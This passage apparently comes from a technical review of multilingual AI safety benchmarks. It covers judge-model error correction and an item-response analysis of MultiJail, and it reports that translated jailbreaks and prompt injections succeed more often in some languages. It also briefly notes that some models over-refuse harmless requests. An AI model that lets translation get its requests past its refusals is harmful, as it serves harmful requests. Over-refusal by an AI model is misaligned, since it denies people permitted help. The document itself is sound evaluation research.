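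The study used a second model judge, but comparing the two judges would probably not have exposed the problem, because they agreed almost equally well in every language, with a kappa of at least 0.86. The institutes also used two judges in their later test of AI agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), but two models can make the same errors.

The choice of judge can even determine whether translation appears to work as an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 50 harmful requests in four low-resource languages. A request counted as a success if the judge classified the reply in at least one language as harmful. The success rate was 96.0 percent when the judge was a program that checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, 62.7 percent with a trained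 classifier, and 2.7 percent with a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Researchers often skip such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers tended to trust model judges too much and to use only one judge. Yet judges' verdicts on identical content change with the language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the most consistent judge, GPT-4o, reached a kappa of only 0.54 between languages on yes-or-no verdicts.

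### How unequal error creates or hides a gap

Suppose a model's answers are unsafe 10 percent of the time in both English and another language. The judge never flags a safe answer, but it catches 90 percent of the unsafe ones in English and only 60 percent in the other language. The evaluator will report unsafe-response rates of 9 and 6 percent, so the model will look safer in the other language although it is equally safe in both.

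The same judge can hide a real gap. If 15 percent of the answers in the second language are unsafe, the reported rate is 9 percent, the same as in English. False alarms raise the reported rate. If the true rate is 10 percent and the judge also flags 5 percent of the safe answers in the second language, the reported rate there is 10.5 percent, and the model looks less safe than in English.

The general formula needs two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe replies that it labels unsafe. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of safe replies that it labels safe. If u is the true unsafe-response rate, the reported rate r will on average be

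r = u × Se + (1 − u) × (1 − Sp)

The first term counts the unsafe replies that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. When unsafe replies are rare, the second term can easily be larger, because the judge has many more safe replies to mislabel.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

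u = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, estimating Se and Sp from a sample of replies that people have also labeled.

As an invented example, suppose native speakers label 100 unsafe and 100 safe replies in one language. The judge flags 60 of the unsafe ones and 2 of the safe ones, so Se is 0.60 and Sp is 0.98. On 1,000 test replies, it reports an unsafe-response rate of 7.8 percent. The corrected rate is

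(0.078 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.058 / 0.58 = 10 percent

This estimate is uncertain because Se and Sp come from a small sample. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where n is the number of test replies and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe replies that people labeled:

[r(1 − r)/n + u²Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − u)²Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

In the example, the 95 percent margin of error is about 5.4 points, so the true rate could be from about 5 to 15 percent. More than half of the variance comes from the last term in the brackets, which depends on just two false alarms. Labeling more safe replies would therefore reduce the margin of error more than labeling more unsafe ones.

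The evaluator would do better to ignore this judge. People who labeled 200 randomly chosen replies would estimate a 10 percent rate to within about 4.2 points. Lee and colleagues also compared seven judges with human votes on chatbot replies and found none accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. Their formula implies that when a tenth of replies are unsafe, a judge equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies must be right about 93 percent of the time before correcting it is worthwhile.

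PPI++ combines the human labels with the judge's labels. It starts from the unsafe-response rate in a random sample of human-labeled replies, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's rate on all the replies and the judge's rate on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less accurate. With 200 random labels and the judge from the example, the margin falls to a little over 3 points.

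All these methods can fail if the judge behaves differently on the labeled replies and the test replies. For example, estimating sensitivity in English and applying it to every language can widen a false gap. In the earlier example, with reported rates of 9 and 6 percent, dividing both by the English sensitivity of 0.9 gives 10 and 6.7 percent, which increases the false gap from 3 to 3.3 percentage points.

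*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows a much worse case, with two models instead of two languages. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened the apparent deficit to 33.0 points. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but with an interval of more than 50 points on either side, because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

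Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one (Se + Sp − 1) for each model, and the difference between models. A multilingual study could report the same value for each language, and the difference between languages. A value near zero means the judge is barely better than guessing, and a large difference between two languages means the same correction cannot be used for both.

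The correction also treats the human labels as correct. If the Japanese annotators are stricter than the French ones, the corrected rates will reflect that difference. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies. The rest, less than a fifth, may come from the annotators.

### Opposite changes that cancel out

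Even when every label is correct, two languages can have equal rates without measurement invariance. The Cantonese annotator found that replies went from acceptable in English to unacceptable in Cantonese about as often as the reverse. The invented counts below show how 100 prompts could produce this result.

| | Cantonese acceptable | Cantonese unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| English acceptable | 80 | 8 |
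| English unacceptable | 8 | 4 |

The model gives acceptable replies to 88 percent of the prompts in each language, yet 16 prompts have different outcomes. As with M-ALERT, fixing only the prompts that failed in English would leave most of the failures in the other language, eight of the twelve in Cantonese. The usual significance tests for paired results would detect no difference, because they compare the number of changes in each direction, and there are eight each way. Some prompts may have DIF that favors English and others DIF that favors Cantonese, with an average of zero.

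Random variation could also produce such changes. The annotator attributed most of them to differences in the content of the replies, but the content can also differ between two runs in the same language. The institutes based their results on a single run in each language. They repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice and judged the runs consistent enough, but did not report how many prompts changed outcome between runs. That number would show how many changes to expect when the language stays the same.

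The Cantonese result also covers only 148 prompts, all on privacy and intellectual property, and omits jailbreaks, where other languages had the largest gaps. Some prompts were not equally harmful in both versions. One asked for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the annotator, who was applying Canadian law, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in 2016.

The average gap between French and English was only about 1 percent because differences between categories canceled out. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on private information and 8 to 10 points better in English on prompt injection. The private information difference could easily be chance, since it amounts to only two or three of the 36 prompts per model. The prompt injection difference, 20 to 25 of 251 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance.

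Korean also had changes in both directions, but they did not cancel out. In 127 cases, the injection results differed between the two languages because the models' replies differed. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in the other 29. Translation clearly weakened the models' resistance overall, but an average would still hide the 29 attacks that failed in Korean.

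Most of these labels came from only a few people. A single native speaker annotated the Telugu replies, and another annotated the Farsi replies. Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading.

The exercise also had too few models for item response theory. Each of the two models was run once, so each prompt has only two yes-or-no results per language from which to estimate its difficulty and discrimination. Repeating the prompts would not help, because estimating discrimination requires many more models, such as the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues used.

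## Separating model, language and prompt: an item response analysis of MultiJail

A model's unsafe-response rate in Swahili depends on how safe the model is in general, how much Swahili weakens its refusals, and how translation affected each prompt. Zhang and colleagues used item response theory (IRT) to estimate these effects separately for MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages.

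The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, nearly all at four sampling settings that make replies more or less random, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each of the ten languages, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and the researchers counted both clear refusals and refusals with only general information as safe. Repetition mattered most in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, where a configuration was more likely to refuse a prompt on some attempts and answer it on others.

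### The formula

Zhang and colleagues extended the two-parameter formula to

P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

where i is the prompt, j the configuration and L the language. The table explains each term, with invented values for one configuration and one prompt in Swahili.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ_j | Safety of the configuration | 2.0 |
| δ_jL | Extra safety of this configuration in this language | 0.3 |
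| β_i | Difficulty of the prompt in English | 0.0 |
| γ_L | Extra difficulty of the language, for all configurations and prompts | 0.5 |
| τ_iL | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | 1.0 |
| α_i | Discrimination of the prompt | 1.0 |

With these values, the probability of a safe response is σ(2.3 − 1.5) = σ(0.8), or 0.69. Without δ it would be 0.62, as in the earlier Swahili example with the same two shifts.

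τ (tau) measures differential item functioning (DIF). A positive τ means that a prompt is harder to refuse in a given language than its English difficulty and the language's overall effect would predict. Because α multiplies everything in the brackets, the same τ has a larger effect on a prompt with a high α. The average α in MultiJail was 2.63, and at that value a τ of 1 could lower the probability of a safe response from 93 to 50 percent.

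In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, which leaves σ(α(θ − β)). So θ is essentially a configuration's safety in English, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as language-agnostic, and δ, γ and τ describe departures from English.

The formula also gives each prompt the same α in every language, so it allows only uniform DIF. Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination was the least stable item property in translated ability tests. On mathematics problems, the average correlation between two languages was 0.48 for difficulty but only about 0.10 for discrimination. If refusals behave similarly, some of τ is actually a change in discrimination. In the earlier example of a prompt whose discrimination halves in Swahili, the log-odds of a safe response fall from 2 to 1 for a configuration with θ = 2. With α fixed at 1, the formula could fit that drop only by shifting another term,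 such as τ, by 1.

### Different values with the same predictions

Suppose an evaluator adds 0.4 to both γ for Swahili and every configuration's δ in Swahili. In the example, the brackets then contain (2 + 0.7) − (0 + 0.9 + 1), which is still 0.8. Every other prediction also stays the same, because the two additions cancel. Collecting more responses would not help the evaluator choose between the two sets of values, since both fit any data equally well.

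The interpretation, including the sign of δ, depends on an assumption. Subtracting 0.5 instead would make γ zero and change δ from 0.3 to −0.2. We would then conclude that Swahili has no general effect on refusal and that this configuration is less safe in Swahili, rather than that Swahili weakens refusal in general and affects this configuration less than most.

There is a similar trade-off between γ and τ, because adding 0.5 to γ and subtracting 0.5 from every prompt's τ also changes nothing. The usual remedy is to use anchor items, but these must be prompts that didn't change between languages. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) works through a five-item example, recast here as refusals. Three prompts behave the same in English and Swahili, and the fourth and fifth are easier to refuse in Swahili, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An evaluator who uses the fifth prompt as the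 anchor assumes that it did not change, so the models appear 0.8 logits safer in Swahili than they are. To fit the same responses, the three unchanged prompts must then appear 0.8 logits harder to refuse, and the fourth 0.2 harder. The evaluator would report DIF in the three unchanged prompts and miss it in the fifth, which changed the most.

### Forty anchors and a sparsity prior

The standard way to find anchors is to start with all the items, remove those that show DIF, and repeat until the set stops changing. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on prompts with an overall safe-response rate between 5 and 95 percent, they had no anchors left. A prompt could be stable in several languages and shift in another, so requiring stability in all ten was too strict. Including prompts outside the 5 to 95 percent range produced anchors, but they covered a narrow range of difficulty. With these anchors,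 the estimates of γ and τ had a correlation of 0.943 in absolute value, so the method barely separated the effect of a language from the effects of its prompts.

The researchers therefore used a looser rule. They kept the filter, computed Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, averaged the results for each prompt, and chose the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. These prompts are the most stable by that measure, but they may still function differently across languages.

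They then added two priors, which are assumptions about likely values that the fitting procedure combines with the data. The prior for the anchors keeps τ very close to zero. Adding 0.5 to γ would require shifting τ by 0.5 for all 40 anchors, which this prior makes extremely improbable, so the anchors largely prevent changes in γ from being offset by changes in τ. The other prompts have a sparsity prior, under which most values of τ are near zero and a few may be large.

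The anchors do nothing about the trade-off between γ and δ, which depends on the priors for those two terms. A library version of the formula, AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.multifacet_twopl* (2026), gives γ a standard deviation of 1 and each δ a standard deviation of 0.5. Since adding a constant to γ and to all 61 values of δ changes no prediction, the most probable values are those that minimize the penalty from the priors:

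γ²/2 + (sum of δ²)/(2 × 0.25)

Setting the derivative with respect to the constant to zero gives γ + 4 × (sum of δ) = 0, so the average δ in each language is −γ/244, or practically zero. Under these priors, δ compares a configuration with the average of the 61, so there will nearly always be some configurations with a positive δ and some with a negative one. Zhang and colleagues report that δ outside English is mostly negative for GPT and Claude and positive for Grok and DeepSeek. These signs show which models do worse or better outside English than the others in the study, and adding different models could change them. Zhang and colleagues instead read them as showing which models are less safe outside English than in it.

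The sparsity prior also has a drawback. Wallin and Huang analyze a simple version that chooses the scale with the smallest total of absolute shifts. When all prompts are equally sharp, this assumes that the median prompt did not shift. In their example, the total is 1.4 on the correct scale and 2.6 with the bad anchor, so the rule chooses the correct scale. If three of the five prompts had shifted by 0.6, the rule would treat those three as unchanged and report DIF in the other two. Wallin and Huang point out that the responses alone cannot justify such an assumption.

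Zhang and colleagues report, as evidence that their prior works, that it brought the correlation between γ and the average τ closer to zero: 0.08, compared with −0.19 under an ordinary normal prior. But this correlation has only nine data points, one for each language other than English, so the difference could easily be chance. A low correlation also doesn't show that either term is correct.

### Models that are least safe in English

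Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations had a higher unsafe-response rate in English than in any other language, whereas the 2023 studies found that models were safest in English. The count comes from the raw rates, so it doesn't depend on the anchors or the priors.

| Developer | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate, all languages (%) | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
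| OpenAI | 3 | 12 | 4.2 to 6.6 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 2.3 to 4.4 | 2 |
| Google | 6 | 24 | 3.5 to 11.8 | 0 |
| xAI | 4 | 16 | 5.3 to 28.1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9 to 3.0 | 4 |

Counting configurations overstates the evidence, because most of the 22 are the same few models at different sampling settings. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. If all ten languages were equally safe, we would expect one or two, so this is unlikely to be chance, although four of the six models are versions of xAI's Grok.

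Grok's gap is large. Its versions that answer without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe responses to 35.4 percent of prompts in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali, their safest language. The rates for the reasoning versions were 10.0 and 6.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that the non-reasoning versions also have the lowest θ in the study, averaging −0.36 compared with 0.92 across all configurations, and take this as confirmation of a real weakness. But θ is essentially a measure of safety in English, so the low θ is the same finding as the high English rate, expressed in different units.

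The reversal also depends on the prompts. When the researchers repeated the test with XSafety, collecting one response per prompt, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Eight of these were GPT configurations, although no GPT configuration had shown the reversal on MultiJail.

Grok might seem safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the prompts. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for signs of misunderstanding in about 200,000 Grok responses.

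| Language | Signs of incomprehension (%) | Unsafe, raw (%) | Unsafe, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 4.0 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 0.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

The rates cover all 16 Grok configurations, and the corrected figures exclude responses that showed incomprehension or that xAI's service had blocked. Across the three low-resource languages, 2.2 percent of responses showed incomprehension. For incomprehension to explain the whole difference between the Bengali and English rates, more than 40 percent of Bengali responses would have to show it, and even a careless audit would almost certainly have found that many.

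The audit also can't rule out that Grok refuses many Bengali requests because they are in Bengali. Its instructions were to count every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so these refusals would be counted as signs of understanding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that text in low-resource languages may trigger safety filters more easily. Testing Grok on harmless Bengali counterparts would help check this, but MultiJail has none.

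Judge error is a less likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues read 300 responses from the configurations that were least safe in English and found detailed help in high-resource languages and short refusals in low-resource ones, which a judge is unlikely to confuse. If GPT-5.2 caught every unsafe response in English and raised no false alarms, it would have to miss 44 percent of the unsafe ones in Bengali to create the gap. Misses on that scale do occur, as in the AI institutes' Japanese results.

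A model may also be willing to help in a low-resource language but unable to do it well. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) gives some evidence of this. When models had to reply in English to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, the average unsafe-response rate rose from 68.9 to 82.2 percent. The requests were the same, so weaker writing in Punjabi may have accounted for some of the apparent safety. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) reports a similar effect in AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Qwen3-Next completed fewer harmful tasks in Hindi and Telugu than in English, mainly because it used its tools badly in those languages. The short refusals that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that Grok's case is different.

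They also suggest that people wrote MultiJail's prompts in English to get past English safety training, so the prompts become somewhat less effective when translated. But every model received the same prompts, and the GPT and Gemini configurations did not show the reversal on MultiJail. The cause may therefore be partly how each company trains its models, which outsiders cannot inspect.

Results on other models are mixed. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on English prompts with overall scores on the same test in four languages, including English. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 overall, and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.45 and 0.48, both in the same direction as the MultiJail result. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both, so it did not show the reversal seen in earlier versions of Grok. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. English makes up a quarter of the overall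 score, so these differences understate the gaps between English and the other three languages. Gemini's average in those three works out to about 0.49. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both, so the test was too easy to show any effect of language on them.

In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), attacks on models that accept both images and text succeeded 27.8 percent of the time in US English and 22.6 percent in Mexican Spanish. The difference depended on the model. Claude's rates were almost identical, at 11.3 percent in English and 11.4 percent in Spanish, while Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2 to 35.6 percent. English-speaking raters judged Qwen Omni less harmful than Pixtral Large (odds ratio 0.70), while Spanish-speaking raters judged it more harmful (1.29). The difference between the two models therefore changed by about 0.6 in log-odds from one language to the other. A single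 γ for Spanish could not produce this change, because γ moves all models equally. A formula for these data would need a term like δ. Different raters graded the two languages, but greater leniency in one group would not explain why text attacks worked less well in Spanish while attacks with explicit images worked better.

### What a large τ picks up

If τ measures how a prompt changed between languages, bad translations should have high values. Zhang and colleagues compared τ with automatic scores of translation quality and found a correlation of about −0.10, so quality explains around 1 percent of the variance in τ. They conclude that translation is a minor factor.

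For most prompts that is probably right, but the figure depends on poor measures. The automatic scores agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings, with average correlations of 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, and a noisy measure will correlate weakly with anything. The native speakers' own ratings also had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01), but they rated only 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, too few to have much influence on a correlation. A bad translation makes a considerable difference when it occurs, since the average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones.

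Among the prompts with extreme values of τ, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, four in Bengali and two in Chinese. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and a question about selling drugs became one about selling medicine. In both languages, the translation of a question about drugging someone's drink left out the drugging.

An answer about warming up a car should not count as unsafe, yet GPT-5.2 graded only 43 percent of the responses to that prompt as safe. Some models may have guessed the original meaning. The grading rules could also be responsible, because both safe grades require a refusal and no grade fits a helpful answer to a question that the translation made harmless. The τ of 8.20 for this prompt may therefore combine a translation error with a grading error.

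Mistranslation can't fully explain the hot-wiring prompt's high τ values. τ was above 5 in seven languages, including Thai, where it was 7.92 and native speakers did not identify a severe error. When a prompt stands out in nearly every other language, the English version may be the unusual one. Models may associate the English phrase with car theft and refuse it more reliably than the request's difficulty would suggest.

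The hot-wiring prompt also distorts the results by subject. Among the 100 largest values of τ, theft had the highest average, 4.02 over 18 cases. Zhang and colleagues cite this as evidence that gaps between languages cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. But eight of the 18 cases are translations of the hot-wiring prompt, and without them the average for theft is about 2.1, lower than for most other subjects. The evidence for weapons is somewhat stronger, with an average of 2.70 over 16 cases.

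To look for causes other than translation errors, native speakers examined 30 cases with a perfect translation rating and an extreme τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these prompts mentioned American institutions such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, and five seemed less threatening or had a different tone in the other culture. The speakers didn't annotate ordinary prompts, and if mismatches are equally common there, they don't explain the extreme τ values. The other 18 cases had no clear cultural explanation. Some may be the failures a safety test is meant to find, in which a model understands a faithful translation of a harmful request and helps anyway.

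### Predicting held-out responses

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the formula predicted responses left out of the fitting. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For comparison, they used a lookup table that predicts each response from how often the configurations in the fitting data refused the same prompt in the same language.

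| Method | Random responses | Unseen language | Unseen model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.940 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| Formula without τ | 0.888 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| Lookup table | 0.896 | 0.500 | 0.863 |

On random held-out responses, adding τ raised the AUC from 0.888 to 0.940. Prompts therefore have their own shifts in particular languages, and these shifts are regular enough to help predict new responses. The alternative values of γ, δ and τ described earlier would give exactly the same predictions, so the improvement doesn't validate the scale.

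The result for an unseen language is less impressive than it looks because the lookup table had no entries for that language, so its predictions were only guesses. The formula used estimates for each prompt and configuration from the other nine languages. A fairer comparison would have been with the prompt's average refusal rate in those languages, which the researchers did not include among their seven predictors. The best alternative they did include, each configuration's overall refusal rate, had an AUC of 0.701. The scores with and without τ are identical because τ cannot be estimated for a language without data.

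The lookup table, which uses the average behavior of other companies' models, predicted an unseen model family's responses better than the formula did. The formula needs responses from a new family to estimate that family's θ and δ. Until someone has tested a new company's model, the formula offers no advantage in predicting which MultiJail prompts the model will fail.

### Changing the anchors and the reference language

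Zhang and colleagues directly tested their rule for choosing anchors by simulating responses in which they knew which prompts had shifted. When half of the prompts shifted in the same direction, 60 percent of the anchors the rule chose were shifted prompts, compared with about 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

A rule based on Lord's chi-square could easily fail in this case, because the statistic requires a common scale before any anchors exist. Suppose half the prompts are harder to refuse in Swahili by 1, and the evaluator aligns the two languages by their average difficulty. The shifted prompts will appear 0.5 harder and the unchanged ones 0.5 easier, so both groups will seem to have shifted by the same amount. Random error in the estimates could then determine which group is chosen as anchors. Wallin and Huang describe the general problem that the current anchors determine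 the scale, which in turn determines which items look suitable as anchors.

It's hard to know how close MultiJail is to the simulated case. A shift shared by every prompt wouldn't be a problem, since γ would absorb it. A problem would arise if refusal carried over to Swahili for about half of the subjects and weakened for the rest, which could plausibly happen if a developer's safety data in Swahili covered only some subjects. The γ for Swahili could then include a gap that exists for only half the prompts, and τ would make the prompts with intact refusals look unusually easy to refuse.

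Using English as the reference language is another assumption, and the estimates are much more sensitive to it than to the random seed. When the researchers refitted the formula with other reference languages, the mean overlap among the 100 prompts with the largest τ was 0.38. When they changed only the random seed, 90 of the top 100 stayed the same.

Some of that instability follows from the definition of τ. If R is the new reference language, then, ignoring the priors,

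new τ_iL = τ_iL − τ_iR

The table applies this to the hot-wiring prompt with Swahili as the reference.

| Language | τ relative to English | τ relative to Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | −8.56 |
| Swahili | 8.56 | 0 |
| Bengali | 8.20 | −0.36 |
| Thai | 7.92 | −0.64 |
| Javanese | 7.46 | −1.10 |
| Korean | 6.50 | −2.06 |
| Vietnamese | 5.45 | −3.11 |
| Italian | 5.03 | −3.53 |

This prompt seems to be a serious problem in seven languages when English is the reference, but when Swahili is the reference, it has no positive τ in any language shown and looks like one that models refuse unusually well in English. The differences between languages are the same in both columns. An evaluator who wants to repair translations should therefore look at a prompt's whole row before attributing the problem to any one language, and should give more weight to prompts that stay on the list under several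 reference languages.

The small number of models also limits the results. Each τ is estimated from 610 responses, but these come from only 16 models, and the sampling settings made little difference to a model's estimated safety. The researchers report a correlation of 0.90 between estimates of τ from two halves of the data, which confirms that random variation in the responses is small but doesn't show that the same prompts would stand out with different models. Refitting with one configuration per model kept θ in almost the same order, and theft was still the subject with the highest τ, but this refit used the same 16 models.

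Most of the 16 models are small or older commercial ones, such as GPT-4.1 nano, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers tested them through the companies' services, which do not show internal activations, so they could not check whether a high τ corresponds to a difference in how a model represents the request. They also could not tell whether Grok's Bengali refusals were caused by the harm or by the language.

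## Whether refusal is one trait: the HarmBench audit and the eight-benchmark analysis

The formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to MultiJail uses a single safety trait, θ, to describe each model across all kinds of harmful requests. If refusal is two or more separate tendencies, a total score mixes them. Detectors of differential item functioning (DIF) that match models on that total can then flag prompts that have nothing wrong with them.

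### How two traits produce false flags

Suppose half the prompts in a test ask for dangerous help, such as weapon instructions, and half ask for the full text of a copyrighted book. Whether a model reproduces a book depends partly on whether it has memorized the text, and it may recall less when the request is in Swahili. Suppose also that an evaluator matches one model's English run with another model's Swahili run because their total scores are the same.

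| Kind of prompt | English: safe (%) | Swahili: safe (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous help | 80 | 60 | 2.67 |
| Copyrighted text | 60 | 80 | 0.38 |
| All prompts | 70 | 70 | – |

With enough sittings like these, a detector would flag every dangerous prompt as 0.98 logits harder to refuse in Swahili, and every copyright prompt as 0.98 logits easier. Yet every prompt has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 in both languages. The sittings differ only in their traits, which are 1.39 for danger and 0.41 for copyright in English, and the reverse in Swahili. If the evaluator matched sittings on the dangerous prompts alone, an English sitting with 80 percent safe replies on those prompts would be compared with Swahili sittings that also had 80 percent, and the flags would disappear.

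*An Investigation of the Effects of Conditioning on Two Ability Estimates* (Mazor, 1993) described this error as mistaking a true group difference in a second ability for DIF. According to *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* (Ackerman and Ma, 2024), this happens only if some items depend on a second trait and groups with the same level of the first trait differ in the second. If Swahili lowered both traits equally, matching on the total would do little harm.

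The model really is less inclined to refuse dangerous requests in Swahili than in English. The flags are false only in that they point to individual prompts when the difference affects a whole category, so an evaluator might spend weeks checking translations.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether one trait is enough to describe responses to HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful prompts. They took results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, and counted a reply as a pass only if two judge models both gave it a perfect score. They analyzed 398 of the prompts: 199 direct requests, 99 contextual requests set in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

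They fitted several formulas to 80 percent of the responses and measured how well each predicted the rest. Their measure, log-loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting the average pass rate of 67 percent would score about 0.63. The last column below converts each log-loss into a typical value of p.

| Formula | Log-loss | Typical p (%) |
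|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63 |
| One trait, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 72 |
| One trait, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72 |
| Two traits, left for the software to find | 0.287 | 75 |
| Three traits: direct, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77 |
| Seven traits, one per subject | 0.255 | 77 |

The figure of 0.470 makes the one-trait view look worse than it is. The two-parameter formula includes equal discriminations as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well as a formula that requires them. The published fit statistics imply that it fitted them much worse, so the software probably failed to find good parameter values. The comparison between 0.322 and 0.258 is fairer, and three traits still predicted better in all five random splits of the data, from all 20 starting points. Stewart and colleagues prefer three traits to seven because three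 predict almost as well with far fewer parameters.

Much of the separation comes from copyright. A model's level on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with its level on contextual ones, but its level on copyright requests correlates at only 0.451 with direct and 0.603 with contextual. Stewart and colleagues suggest that memorization explains this. When they removed the copyright prompts, the log-loss was 0.293 with one trait and 0.278 with two. The improvement appeared in all five splits, but it was much smaller than the 0.064 on the full set, and the one-trait formula here was the two-parameter version that had fitted badly before. Direct and contextual requests may well depend on slightly different traits, but the evidence is weaker.

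The researchers then looked for DIF between developers rather than representations. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them first on the single score and then on scores for each kind of prompt.

| Models matched on | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 13 | 17 |
| Score for each of three request types | 1 | 2 |
| Score for each of seven subjects | 2 | 5 |

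Most flags disappeared, as expected from the two-trait example. But these counts use a strict threshold, which allows only a 5 percent chance of any false flag among all the prompts in a score. With a separate 5 percent threshold for each prompt, Mantel-Haenszel flags fell from 94 to 50 when the researchers matched within request types. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some differences between the developers probably remained.

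Matching within a category can also hide a real difference. If one developer's models were worse at refusing cybercrime requests in general, their cybercrime scores would be lower, and matching on those scores would hide the difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in flags doesn't rule out real differences between developers in particular subjects. Similarly, a model that no longer refused any weapons requests in Swahili might produce no flags after matching on the weapons score.

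### Three factors in eight benchmarks

A larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), combined eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. The researchers collected responses from up to 192 models and fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight scores. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data, to look for a smaller number of traits behind the correlated scores.

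One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the scores, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The researchers chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

| Factor | Benchmarks | How replies were graded |
|---|---|---|
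| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity score; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on it, so a high refusal score partly reflects a tendency to refuse too much.

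The other two factors are harder to interpret. AdvBench contains plain harmful requests, yet it falls under contextual harm, not with HarmBench. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusal but falls under truthfulness. The groups match the grading methods exactly, so some of the separation may come from the judges rather than the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names only summarize which benchmarks go together.

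The number of factors is also uncertain. Some of the researchers' criteria indicated two and others three, and the researchers regard only the finding of at least two as robust. They reached the same conclusion when they fitted formulas directly to the individual prompts, without first scoring each benchmark. Adding a second factor greatly improved predictions for held-out models, a third improved them by about half as much, and a fourth added little.

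### Why MultiJail appears to have one trait

Zhang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about MultiJail, that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. They compared the first two eigenvalues of the responses, which measure how much variation the strongest and second-strongest patterns account for. The first was 7.37 times the second, well above their cutoff of 3. In XSafety the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

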